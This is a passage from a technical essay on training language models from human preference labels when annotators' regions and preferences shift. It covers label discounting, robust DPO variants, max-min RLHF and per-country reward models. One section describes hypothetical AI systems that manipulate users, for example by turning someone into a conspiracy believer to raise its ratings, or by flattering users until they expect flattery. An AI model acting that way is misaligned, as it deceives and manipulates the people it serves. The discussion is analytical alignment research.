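If all the users live in region B, discounting old labels helps, but weighting by region works better. Dropping region A's labels would leave 51% of the data, all of it from region B. The discount leaves an effective sample of 39%, and region A still has 8% of the weight. The discount has an advantage only if the developer did not record where the annotators live, or if region B's own preferences have also changed.

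The discount can also remove almost all of a country's influence. Suppose a developer hires a vendor in one country for only the first 33 steps, and that country supplies 30% of the labels during those steps. Its labels make up about 10% of the total but receive only 0.8% of the weight.

If a product spreads to new countries and the developer hires annotators there, recent annotators may be a good guide to current users. Giving old labels less weight then brings the regional mix of labels closer to that of users. This is still a rough substitute for weighting labels directly by users' locations, and it fails if the developer instead hires where wages are low or where a vendor has opened an office.

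A developer who suspects both kinds of change can discount within each region and then fix the regions' totals. If $u_c$ is region $c$'s share of the users, label $i$ from that region gets the weight

$$k_i = u_c\;\frac{\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}}{\sum_{j \in c} \gamma^{\,T-t_j-1}}$$

Newer labels then count more than older ones from the same region, but hiring more annotators in one country does not increase that country's influence.

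Prompt shift, which Son and colleagues assume does not happen, needs similar care. If early annotators judged mostly health questions and later ones mostly code, discounting old labels would remove much of the evidence about health questions, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

### How much do preferences really drift?

Giving old labels less weight within a region is worthwhile only if people there change their minds, and few studies measure this directly. The best evidence comes from *Moral Change or Noise?*, in which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session.

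When participants saw the same comparison repeatedly, they gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the choice was harder. Each comparison appeared twice in a session, so some of this inconsistency arose within a single sitting. Participants with a constant 85% chance of choosing one patient would depart from their usual answer about 15% of the time even if their preferences never changed.

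The researchers looked for change over time by fitting a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less closely the two models matched, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

They also divided participants by how stable their answers and fitted models were. The 153 people who were least stable on both measures seemed to change how much importance they gave to factors such as a patient's number of children. This change grew strongly from session to session (correlation 0.74), but it was measured as a running total that can never fall, so random variation between sessions would also make it grow.

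The effect on prediction matters more to developers. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The error rate for the least stable group also rose with the number of questions since training, and the increase was significant in three of four tests. Old labels therefore seem to become less useful for predicting some people's choices, even within two weeks. However, these participants may instead have answered more carelessly in later sessions, which would also raise the error rate.

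Even when individuals' preferences really change, the overall distribution may not. If ten people in a hundred switch from answer 1 to answer 2 and ten others switch the other way, the overall shares stay the same, and a model that serves everyone gains nothing from giving old labels less weight. Choices about kidneys may be more stable or less stable than choices between chatbot answers, and changes over years could be much larger than changes over days.

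Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which PRISM participants had rated the same chatbot answer inconsistently, and classified only one as a real instability in preferences. This is limited evidence about whether preferences change over time, because PRISM wasn't designed to track people over long periods.

Newer labels can also be worse than old ones. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from people who each classified 200 images in a row. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but for 18 people it fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second half of the session. A discount applied in weekly steps would treat both halves alike, so this kind of fatigue would do little harm. A decline over a whole contract, for example if deadlines get tighter, would be more harmful. If the strain on annotators that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe built up over a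 contract, the discount would give the most weight to labels made under the most strain.

Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend different methods depending on why people's choices change. Giving recent choices more weight may suit people who have thought further and changed their minds. For random inconsistency, they recommend methods that tolerate noisy labels. Because choices alone don't show the cause, the researchers suggest also asking people for their reasons.

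### Windows, change points and selective forgetting

A sliding window is a simpler method that gives full weight to labels from the last $w$ steps and ignores the rest. Son and colleagues compared it with their discount on the artificial data, where preferences had been stable for the last 34 steps. A window of 33 steps eventually reached about the same accuracy as the discount but took longer to train, and a window of 10 steps was slower still. Windows longer than the stable period did worse because they included outdated labels. Son and colleagues did not test sliding windows on language models.

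With regional data, windows have the same weakness as discounts, but it is more extreme. If a country's annotators all worked before the window began, their preferences have no influence.

With change-point detection, the developer compares labels from before and after each possible date and discards the old ones only if the difference is too large to be due to chance. The developer therefore keeps the whole dataset when preferences are stable. The method works best for sudden changes, because a slow drift may have no clear starting date, and the model may have been out of date for months by the time the difference is statistically significant.

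Applied to the pooled labels, a change-point test would still mistake a mix shift for drift. If the developer has recorded each annotator's region, the change in the pooled preference between rounds $t$ and $t'$ can be split in two:

$$\bar p_{t'} - \bar p_t = \underbrace{\sum_c (w_{c,t'} - w_{c,t})\,p_{c,t}}_{\text{mix shift}} + \underbrace{\sum_c w_{c,t'}\,(p_{c,t'} - p_{c,t})}_{\text{preference drift}}$$

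In the earlier two-region example, the pooled preference for answer 1 fell from 69% to 48% when region A's share of the labels fell from 70% to 40%. The first term accounts for all 21 points, so the developer should adjust the regions' weights and keep the old labels.

For this to work, annotators in each region have to judge some of the same pairs of answers in every round. Otherwise, a change in the prompts or answers could look like drift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change within a region at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 1,570 independent labels from that region in each round. Detecting a 21-point change would take only about 90.

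Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, look for changes in individual users. Their system doesn't retrain a language model. It chooses which of several models' answers to show, and a small neural network predicts how the user will rate each one. After every rating $r$, the system updates a running average of its prediction errors for that user:

$$e_u \leftarrow 0.3\,e_u + 0.7\,|r - \hat r|$$

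where $\hat r$ is the predicted rating. If an error is larger than the user's running average, the system becomes less certain about answers with similar features and tries more alternatives. Someone who starts to prefer longer answers may still want the same level of formality. A discount or window would discard evidence about both, whereas this method aims to forget only what it knew about length.

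A test of the method on PRISM simulated a reversal of preferences in half of the 1,500 participants. The method scored 4.0 points higher than always choosing the answer with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than sliding windows and discounts. When preferences were stable, it performed about as well as always choosing the answer with the best predicted rating.

Tracking individual users should also help with mix shift. New users from another country would have their own error averages, so their arrival would not by itself raise the system's uncertainty about existing users. But the method needs repeated ratings from the same people, which many preference datasets do not have. It also reacts to noise, not just to real change. The system increases its uncertainty after about 40% of interactions, so a large error is weak evidence that a user's preferences have changed. As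 with non-stationary DPO, the drift in the test was simulated.

### Whose preferences should count when they change?

Even if a method detected every change in preferences, it would still be unclear whether the new preferences should replace the old ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her latest preference is clear, but it isn't obvious that the assistant should follow it.

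The problem is harder when the AI system itself can change what people want. In another of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially values the first one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer who values each further one at +100. Over three or more steps, the system gets the highest total rating by converting Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

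Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system could have:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
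| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their preferences' development unchanged | May rule out almost any action |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
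| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

All eight either risk unwanted influence or can make the system too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution.

Son and colleagues place their method closest to the privileged and initial objectives. The method treats preferences at the end of data collection as the correct ones, so people later use a model that reflects their past preferences. Treating the latest preferences as correct is reasonable when new information has changed people's minds, as when medical advice improves, but harder to defend if the previous version of the model caused the change. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, they come to expect flattery, and the developer collects new labels from them. A heavy discount would give little weight to the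 labels from before the flattery began, which are the best evidence of what people wanted without it.

Regular retraining may not solve this. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a system has shaped someone's preferences, that person may sincerely ask for more of the same behaviour each time the developer collects new data.

If the mix of annotators has changed but their preferences have not, the developer is choosing between two groups of people whose preferences are equally current, so the date on a label is no reason to favour either group.

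## Does it help to train for the worst case?

Reweighting labels by region works only if the developer knows where the users live, and discounting old labels works only if the newest annotators resemble those users. Worst-case training doesn't depend on either condition, because the developer defines a range of possible populations and trains the policy to do as well as it can on the least favourable one. *DARC* (2026) points out that a good average score can hide persistent failures for particular groups.

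The range of cases to prepare for depends on what the developer has recorded. If each label comes with its annotator's region, the range can include every possible mix of those regions. Otherwise, the developer has to prepare for any dataset similar enough to the training data, which is a much vaguer target.

### When the developer knows each label's region

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, proposed training on the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss. If $\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$ is the DPO loss on the labels from group $g$, the objective is

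$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\,\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_g \alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ cannot be negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average of several losses is highest when the largest loss has all the weight.

The groups' shares of the labels do not appear in this objective. If a developer hires more annotators in one region, the estimate of that region's loss becomes more precise, but the objective stays the same. Group robust preference optimisation therefore protects against mix shift among the annotators, as long as every region supplies enough labels.

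The algorithm adjusts the weights and the policy in turn. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a label at random. Call its region $g$ and its current loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that region's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell N/N_g)$, where $N$ is the total number of labels, $N_g$ is the number from region $g$ and $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the policy on this label, with the gradient multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

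The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for labels from small regions coming up less often. Suppose two regions supply equal numbers of labels, their losses are 0.3 and 1.2, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After ten labels from each, the weights have moved from 50% each to 14% and 86%. The second region's weight keeps growing as long as its loss is larger.

In the earlier two-region example, 90% of people in region A and 20% in region B prefer answer 1. For a region where a share $p$ prefers answer 1, the loss at a reward gap of $\Delta$ is $\log(1+e^{\Delta}) - p\,\Delta$. Both regions have a loss of 0.69 when the gap is zero. A positive gap raises region B's loss and a negative one raises region A's, so worst-case training sets the gap to zero. The policy then gives the two answers equally often if the reference policy did. This result is the same whether region A supplies 70% of the labels or 40%, whereas ordinary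 DPO favours answer 1 in the first case and answer 2 in the second.

The result is different if both regions prefer answer 1, by 90% and 60%. The best gap for the worst case is then 0.41, which fits the 60% region. People there disagree more, so even a perfect model has a loss of 0.67 in that region, compared with 0.33 in the other. A region can therefore have a high loss because its people are divided, even when the model serves them well. A developer could subtract each region's lowest achievable loss before comparing regions, but estimating it would require several labels for each pair.

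Worst-case training also has a weaker guarantee when one region supplies few labels. For a convex and bounded loss, Ramesh and colleagues prove a bound on the error after $T$ steps that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ but grows with the square root of $N/N_g$, where $N$ is the total number of labels and $N_g$ is the number from the smallest group. If one of five regions supplies 0.1% of the labels instead of 20%, the bound is about 14 times as large. A developer with only a handful of annotators in a country would also be letting those few people's choices steer the whole model.

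### A test on five countries

Ramesh and colleagues include the group in the prompt, so their policy can answer differently for each country, which greatly reduces the conflict between regions. In the two-region example, a policy given the user's region can give answer 1 in region A and answer 2 in region B. The researchers prove that, for a fully flexible policy, maximising the worst group's reward (minus the usual penalty) has the same solution as ordinary reward maximisation. Worst-case weights then matter only when a model cannot fit every group equally well, for instance because some groups' answers are harder to learn.

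They tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, using between 309 and 712 questions for each of five countries: Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country. The most popular option in that country was the preferred answer, and a randomly chosen alternative was the rejected one. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one:

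$$\ell_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Over five training runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher reward accuracy for the worst-served country than the ordinary version. The gap in loss between the best-served and worst-served countries also narrowed.

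The algorithm gave more weight to groups 2 and 5, which had scored worst before preference training. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they list them, these groups are Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied more questions than any other country, so weighting countries by the inverse of their amount of data would have reduced its influence. Worst-case training can give more weight to a group that is hard to learn even when it has plenty of data.

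Simulations in the same paper support this. They compared the robust method with simple reweighting by group size, using two groups with a total of 300 comparisons. The two methods performed similarly when the groups differed only in size, but the robust method did clearly better when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. However, in some setups the robust version of identity preference optimisation overfitted and chose worse answers than the ordinary version.

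The five-country test provides real but narrow regional evidence. The researchers set aside 10% of the questions for testing, which leaves about 31 for China. They also used only the most popular option, which removed all disagreement within each country. The trained model is better at predicting what most Egyptians would say in a survey when the prompt mentions Egypt, but the test doesn't measure whether Egyptians would prefer its answers to their own questions. A chatbot would also need to know where each user lives before it could apply the method.

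### When only the annotator is known

Chakraborty and colleagues take a similar approach to RLHF. They fit one reward model per group, then train a single policy for whichever group currently does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

In each round, the developer calculates every group's average reward under the current policy, then runs a proximal policy optimisation update on the reward of the group with the lowest average. *MPO* (2025) connects this max-min approach to the more familiar one of training on a weighted sum of rewards, since the max-min policy is the one obtained with the least favourable weights.

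The method needs a record of which annotator gave each label, but not of which group each annotator belongs to. It starts with a chosen number of reward models and assigns every annotator to the model that best predicts that person's choices. It then refits each model on its own annotators and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In a test with 60 simulated annotators from two equal groups, it had placed every annotator in the right group after four rounds.

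Real regions would be harder to recover than the simulated groups, which the researchers designed to differ. Country explains only a small part of the variation between real people, so the method would probably sort them by whatever divides them most, such as their preferences about answer length. Someone in Brazil could end up in the same cluster as someone in France. This grouping might be better for the policy, but it would not guarantee that the policy serves any particular country well.

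The researchers compared the resulting policy with ordinary RLHF on three pairs of simulated groups. These are the win rates against the original model, Tulu 2 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Pair of groups | Max-min | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
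| Third pair | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The second figure in the 10:1 column is for the minority, and the max-min policy beats it by 10 to 15 percentage points. But the max-min policy appears to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where the gains are 1 to 2 points for one group and 2 to 8 for the other. With only 50 test prompts, differences of this size could be due to chance.

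Neither group had to give anything up, which is unusual for a method that favours the worst-off. This may be because their preferences were compatible, as they were in a smaller experiment with GPT-2. Most of the simulated users in that experiment wanted positive film reviews and the rest wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But when people in one region want a blunt reply and people in another want a gentle one, a single reply cannot satisfy both.

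The max-min objective also depends on comparing rewards between groups, and people's choices alone are not enough to determine how those rewards compare. Group robust preference optimisation avoids this problem because the DPO loss depends only on the difference in reward between two answers.

### When nobody recorded the region

Xu and colleagues list geography first among the reasons why users' preferences may differ from the training data. Their method, distributionally robust DPO, assumes no information about groups. If $\mathsf{P}^o$ is the distribution that produced the training examples and $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the DPO loss on example $z$ for a policy with parameters $\theta$, the objective is

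$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\mathsf{P}:\,D(\mathsf{P},\,\mathsf{P}^o)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathsf{P}}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

The inner maximum covers every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution. Specialists call this set of distributions an uncertainty set or an ambiguity set, the term Dong (2026) uses in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Each example consists of a prompt, two answers and a label, so distributions in the set can differ from the training distribution in any of these. Xu and colleagues developed two versions, which measure distance differently.

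**The KL version** uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The least favourable distribution then gives more weight to examples with a high loss:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature that the developer chooses. At each step, the algorithm computes these weights, takes the weighted average of the losses and updates the policy.

Suppose four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the weight of the last example rises from 25% to 55%, and each of the others falls to 15%. At a temperature of 0.1, the last example has more than 99.99% of the weight. Xu and colleagues used temperatures from 0.005 to 0.1 in their benchmark experiments, so even small differences in loss strongly affected the weights.

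**The Wasserstein version** measures how far one would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into the other. Its uncertainty set can therefore include examples that are close to the training data but not in it. The exact problem is too hard to solve for a language model, so Xu and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + \rho_0\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_z\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\big\|_2^2}$$

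The penalty is large when a small change in an example would greatly change its loss. The constant $\rho_0$ sets its strength.

Both versions have a slower guaranteed rate of learning than ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues prove that, for log-linear policies and sufficiently varied data, the error in the policy's parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. For ordinary DPO the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. These are upper limits on the error, and the researchers leave open whether a better proof could close the gap. Each bound limits the distance to the method's own ideal policy, so neither shows how well that policy would suit users in a new country.

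### What the KL weights do to a divided population

The effect of the KL version is easy to calculate for a single pair of answers with many labels. If the developer treats the weights as fixed within each step, training settles at a reward gap of

$$\Delta = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

where $\bar p$ is the pooled preference. Ordinary DPO learns the logarithm by itself, so the KL version only shrinks the gap. It never changes which answer the policy favours.

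In the two-region example, when region A supplies 70% of the labels, the pooled preference is 69% and the ordinary gap is 0.80. At a temperature of 1, the gap falls to 0.40. With $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the policy's odds of giving answer 1 from about 3,000 to 1 to about 55 to 1. Stopping DPO training early gave the same odds in the earlier calculation. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds fall to about 2 to 1.

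This makes the policy less one-sided, which benefits region B. But region A's 10% who prefer answer 2 get the same extra weight as region B's 80%, because the method cannot distinguish between them. Even if all users lived in region B, the policy would still lean towards the answer most of them reject.

### What Xu and colleagues tested

In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences for text that expressed fear and, to a much smaller extent, anger. They then shifted the test preferences towards anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the test preferences moved away from the training mix, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable and outperformed it. This controlled shift is much like a change in the shares of two regions. However, a policy that had changed less during training would also give stable results.

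The second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 objectives. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on pairs of objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, and tested it on five objectives, including honesty and coherence. Both robust versions beat ordinary DPO on all five, whichever pair they had trained on. In one run, the two training objectives were also among the five test objectives. Protection against a shift probably doesn't explain the gains on those two, because there was so little shift. The robust versions may have overfitted less.

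For the third experiment, the researchers generated ten answers to each prompt and used ArmoRM to pick the best and worst for training. They then ran standard benchmarks. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, as fractions of the maximum score, were:

| Benchmark | Ordinary DPO | KL version, $\tau = 0.005$ | KL version, $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
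| BBH (varied difficult tasks) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| MUSR (multistep reasoning) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The KL version followed instructions much better and was far better at mathematics, but its MUSR score fell by 8 to 10 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the MUSR score fell by only 1 point, and the instruction-following score rose from 0.55 to 0.74. The Wasserstein version raised that model's instruction-following score to 0.62 and barely changed its other scores. Xu and colleagues did not report Wasserstein results for the 8-billion-parameter model because of how much computation the method needs.

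This table leaves out the models' scores before preference training. A MATH score of 0.03 is so low that ordinary DPO may have damaged the model. If so, the KL version's main advantage would be that it did less damage. Benchmark questions also have correct answers, so these results measure how well a model keeps its abilities rather than how well it suits people with other preferences.

Although geography motivates the paper, these three experiments contain no regional data and use classifiers and automatic reward models in place of people. The results suggest that robust DPO can help when training and test objectives differ. The case for using it across countries assumes that differences between countries are similar to the differences tested here.

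### A minority or a mistake?

A label can have a high loss because it comes from a minority region or because the annotator made a mistake. Suppose 31% of labels favour answer 2. In one dataset, most of these labels come from people in region B who prefer it. In another, everyone prefers answer 1 and the 31% are mistakes. Without information about the annotators, the two datasets are identical, so the KL version treats them the same way.

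This can cause mistakes when one answer is simply wrong. Suppose 95% of labels favour the correct answer and 5% are errors. At a temperature of 0.05, the gap shrinks from 2.94 to 0.14. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an indifferent reference policy, a fully trained policy would give the wrong answer about 20% of the time, whereas a policy trained with ordinary DPO would almost never give it. A developer can reduce this risk by checking labels for noise before training and using a higher temperature.

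Recording the region helps distinguish random mistakes from regional preferences, because random mistakes should be spread across regions while a regional preference is concentrated in one. But if the vendor for one country does careless work, that country will have a high loss, and group robust preference optimisation will give the careless labels more weight.

The KL version also cannot represent people who are missing from the data, because it only changes the weights of existing examples. If nobody in Egypt labelled any answers, adjusting the temperature won't show what Egyptians prefer. The Wasserstein version can go beyond the recorded examples, but it guards against small changes in every direction, without any information about how Egyptian preferences differ.

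Choosing the size of the uncertainty set is hard for the same reason. If region A's share falls from 70% to 40%, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new shares is 0.19. In the example with four losses, moving the last example from 25% to 55% of the weight gives a divergence of 0.20. A set large enough to cover a realistic change in hiring therefore also covers distributions in which a quarter of the labels gets about half the weight, whether or not any real population looks like that.

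*TPO* (2026) makes the set more specific by separating three levels of change: the groups' shares (mix shift), the prompts within a group (prompt shift), and a group's preferences for a given prompt and pair of answers (preference drift). Each group has its own limit on how far its preferences can move. A developer who expects hiring to change but preferences to stay stable could allow for a large change in shares and only a small change in preferences.

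Even the narrower set makes the model more cautious. Suppose a preference of 69% can move by up to 10 points either way. The least favourable value is 59%, so the reward gap falls from 0.80 to 0.36. If the range includes 50%, the best worst-case gap is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that pair.

### The cost to the average user

Protecting the worst-off region usually makes the model worse for other people. If 70% of users live in region A of the two-region example, training for the worst case lowers the share of all users who get the answer they prefer from 69% to 50%.

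Ramesh and colleagues offer a compromise between the two objectives:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi) \;+\; \chi\,\max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$$

The developer sets the group weights $\mu_g$, for example to each region's share of users, and chooses $\chi$ between 0 (only the average counts) and 1 (only the worst group counts). With 70% of users in region A, $\beta = 0.1$ and a policy that cannot see the user's region, the two-region example gives:

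| $\chi$ | Policy gives answer 1 | Region A users who get the answer they prefer | Region B users who get the answer they prefer | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 88% | 21% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 78% | 29% | 63% |
| 0.35 | 68% | 64% | 39% | 57% |
| 0.39 or more | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Most of the change happens between $\chi = 0.2$ and $\chi = 0.39$, because a low $\beta$ turns small changes in the reward gap into large changes in the policy. A developer who picked 0.2 as a modest concession to region B would achieve almost nothing, and picking 0.5 would give the full worst-case solution. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. The useful range depends on how much the regions disagree, so it would also vary between pairs of answers.

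Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on what is at stake, and preference labels don't record that. For questions like the one about Pell Grants, it may be worth accepting slightly worse answers for most users to prevent serious harm to a few. Worst-case training can't identify those questions because it chooses which group to protect by training loss, regardless of how much that group has at stake. Ramesh and colleagues report that it has no significant advantage over ordinary training when the groups supply similar amounts of data and their preferences are about equally hard to learn.

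Much of this trade-off comes from giving everyone the same policy. If the developer knows where users live and lets the policy answer differently by region, 90% of users in region A and 80% in region B can get the answer they prefer, and improving results for one region doesn't have to worsen them for the other.

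## Does it help to train a separate reward model for each country?

A developer who knows where users live can train a reward model on each country's labels and use it to train a policy for people there. But most countries supply few labels, and a model trained on a few dozen people may learn those people's quirks rather than their country's preferences. In steerable cultural preference optimisation, Oh and colleagues therefore start with a reward model trained on broad preference data, which they call the global model, and adjust it with one country's labels.

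### Filtering and weighting

The first stage is a filter. Let $y_+$ be the answer a local annotator preferred and $y_-$ the one they rejected. The developer keeps the pair only if the global model gives the annotator's choice a probability below a threshold $\tau$:

$$p_{\mathrm{glo}}(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) < \tau$$

Setting $\tau = 0.5$ keeps only the pairs that the global model and the annotator rank differently. The aim is to avoid training on preferences that the global model already predicts.

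In the second stage, the developer multiplies each remaining pair's loss by a weight:

$$W = \min\Big(e^{\,(r_{\mathrm{glo}}(x,y_+)\,-\,r_{\mathrm{glo}}(x,y_-))/\beta},\; 1\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a temperature, not the KL penalty coefficient. At $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of −1 gives a weight of 0.37 and a gap of −3 gives 0.05, so the strongest disagreements count least. The paper's worked examples follow this formula, but its verbal definition of a divergent preference is one where the global model gives the annotator's choice a high probability, which contradicts the formula.

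Weighting the labels partly offsets the bias that filtering introduces. Suppose the global model scores answer B higher than answer A by 1, and 20% of people in a country prefer A. Filtering at 0.5 removes every label for B and leaves only labels for A, even though 80% of people there prefer B. The weight limits this bias by counting each remaining label as 0.37 of a label.

Weighting without filtering has the opposite effect. If a share $p$ of local people prefer A and the global model favours B by $g$, the fitted reward gap at $\beta = 1$ is

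$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - g$$

When A has an 80% local majority, the fitted model therefore gives A the higher score only if $g$ is below 1.39. The model predicts 60% support for A at $g = 1$ and 17% at $g = 3$.

### Results in seven countries

Oh and colleagues used PRISM to fine-tune the OpenAssistant reward model separately for each of the seven countries in which they had tested it untuned. They report accuracy on all of each country's test pairs and on the contested pairs, where local annotators contradict the global model. Together, these figures imply the accuracy on the uncontested pairs in the last column:

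| Method | All pairs | Contested pairs | Uncontested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model, untuned | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Plain fine-tuning on the country's data | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| Filtering alone | 46.9% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Weighting alone | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| Both stages, first settings | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% |
| Both stages, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | 88% |

Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.6 points on average but lowered it in South Africa from 64.1% to 61.8%. Accuracy rose most in Mexico, from 51.6% to 60.9%, though Mexico had the smallest test set.

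Filtering alone did worse than guessing. The model matched annotators on 63% of the contested pairs but only 35% of the others (last two columns). This suggests that it had partly learned to reverse the global model's choices, because every training example was a case where the global model was wrong.

The tuned method had the highest average, but it beat plain fine-tuning by only 1.3 points, and each average has a standard error of about 1.1 points even if all the test pairs are independent. The researchers also split participants into only training and test groups and compared settings on the test pairs, so the tuned method's average is probably too high.

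On contested pairs, the tuned method chose the local annotators' answer only 28.7% of the time, hardly more often than plain fine-tuning did. Its filter is much looser than in the original idea because, with $\tau = 0.7$, it also keeps pairs on which the global model weakly agrees with the annotator. These make up about 30% of the remaining pairs and have full weight, so they account for roughly half of the total training weight.

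Pairs chosen with the global model gave an average accuracy of 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for the same number of pairs chosen at random, when the researchers weighted both sets the same way.

With the stronger Tülu 3 reward model, local labels made almost no difference to accuracy. The average was 62.6% without fine-tuning, 62.9% with plain fine-tuning, 61.8% with the tuned method and 63.0% with weighting alone. Accuracy for Mexico stayed between 52% and 54% under all the methods. Switching from OpenAssistant to Tülu 3, with no fine-tuning, helped as much on average as fine-tuning OpenAssistant on each country's labels.

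The results look more impressive in a second test, on GlobalOpinionQA, but the researchers included only countries where their method had done best on PRISM, and they did not compare it with plain fine-tuning. The match between reward scores and public opinion rose from 83.0% to 89.7% on average across Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, though it fell slightly in Australia.

Oh and colleagues evaluated reward models but did not use them to train a chatbot, so they did not test whether people in any of the seven countries would prefer it. They also caution that PRISM's English conversations may not reveal what Chileans or Mexicans want in Spanish.

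### Is a strong disagreement a mistake?

Oh and colleagues mute strong disagreements for two reasons. First, a label may reflect a real local preference or an error, and they argue that error becomes more likely the further the label departs from a strong consensus. Second, they want to keep extreme views within a country from dominating its model. The most extreme cases in their data include a reply about slicing a cheesecake that ends in stray computer code, which few people in any country would want.

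Labels that strongly disagree with the global model may reflect the preferences that most distinguish a country. If most people there firmly reject an answer that the global model rates highly, each of their labels gets a small weight. The formula doesn't account for how many local annotators agree, so it gives a label the same weight whether the whole country shares that preference or one annotator was careless.

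The global model can also be wrong. A Canadian participant asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese. They preferred a reply that started answering the question over one that opened with "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language". The global model scored the second reply higher by 6.25, which gives the participant's sensible choice a weight of 0.002 at $\beta = 1$. The disagreement does not reflect a preference specific to Canadians.

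Collecting several labels for the same pair within a country would distinguish local preferences from careless labelling better than measuring the size of the disagreement with the global model. If nine out of ten annotators in a country choose the response that the global model ranks lower, carelessness is an unlikely cause. A developer could then give less weight to a label that conflicts with the global model unless other annotators in that country agree with it.

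### Inferring a person's preferences from their choices

Another approach ignores countries and learns from each person's own comparisons. Many of these methods combine a small set of shared reward functions:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_k$ scores a different quality, which might turn out to be brevity or warmth, and the weight $w_{u,k}$ measures how much that quality matters to person $u$. Everyone's labels help train the shared functions $\phi_k$, so for a new user the developer has to estimate only the weights. Two people in different countries can have the same weights.

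The main methods differ in how they represent a person:

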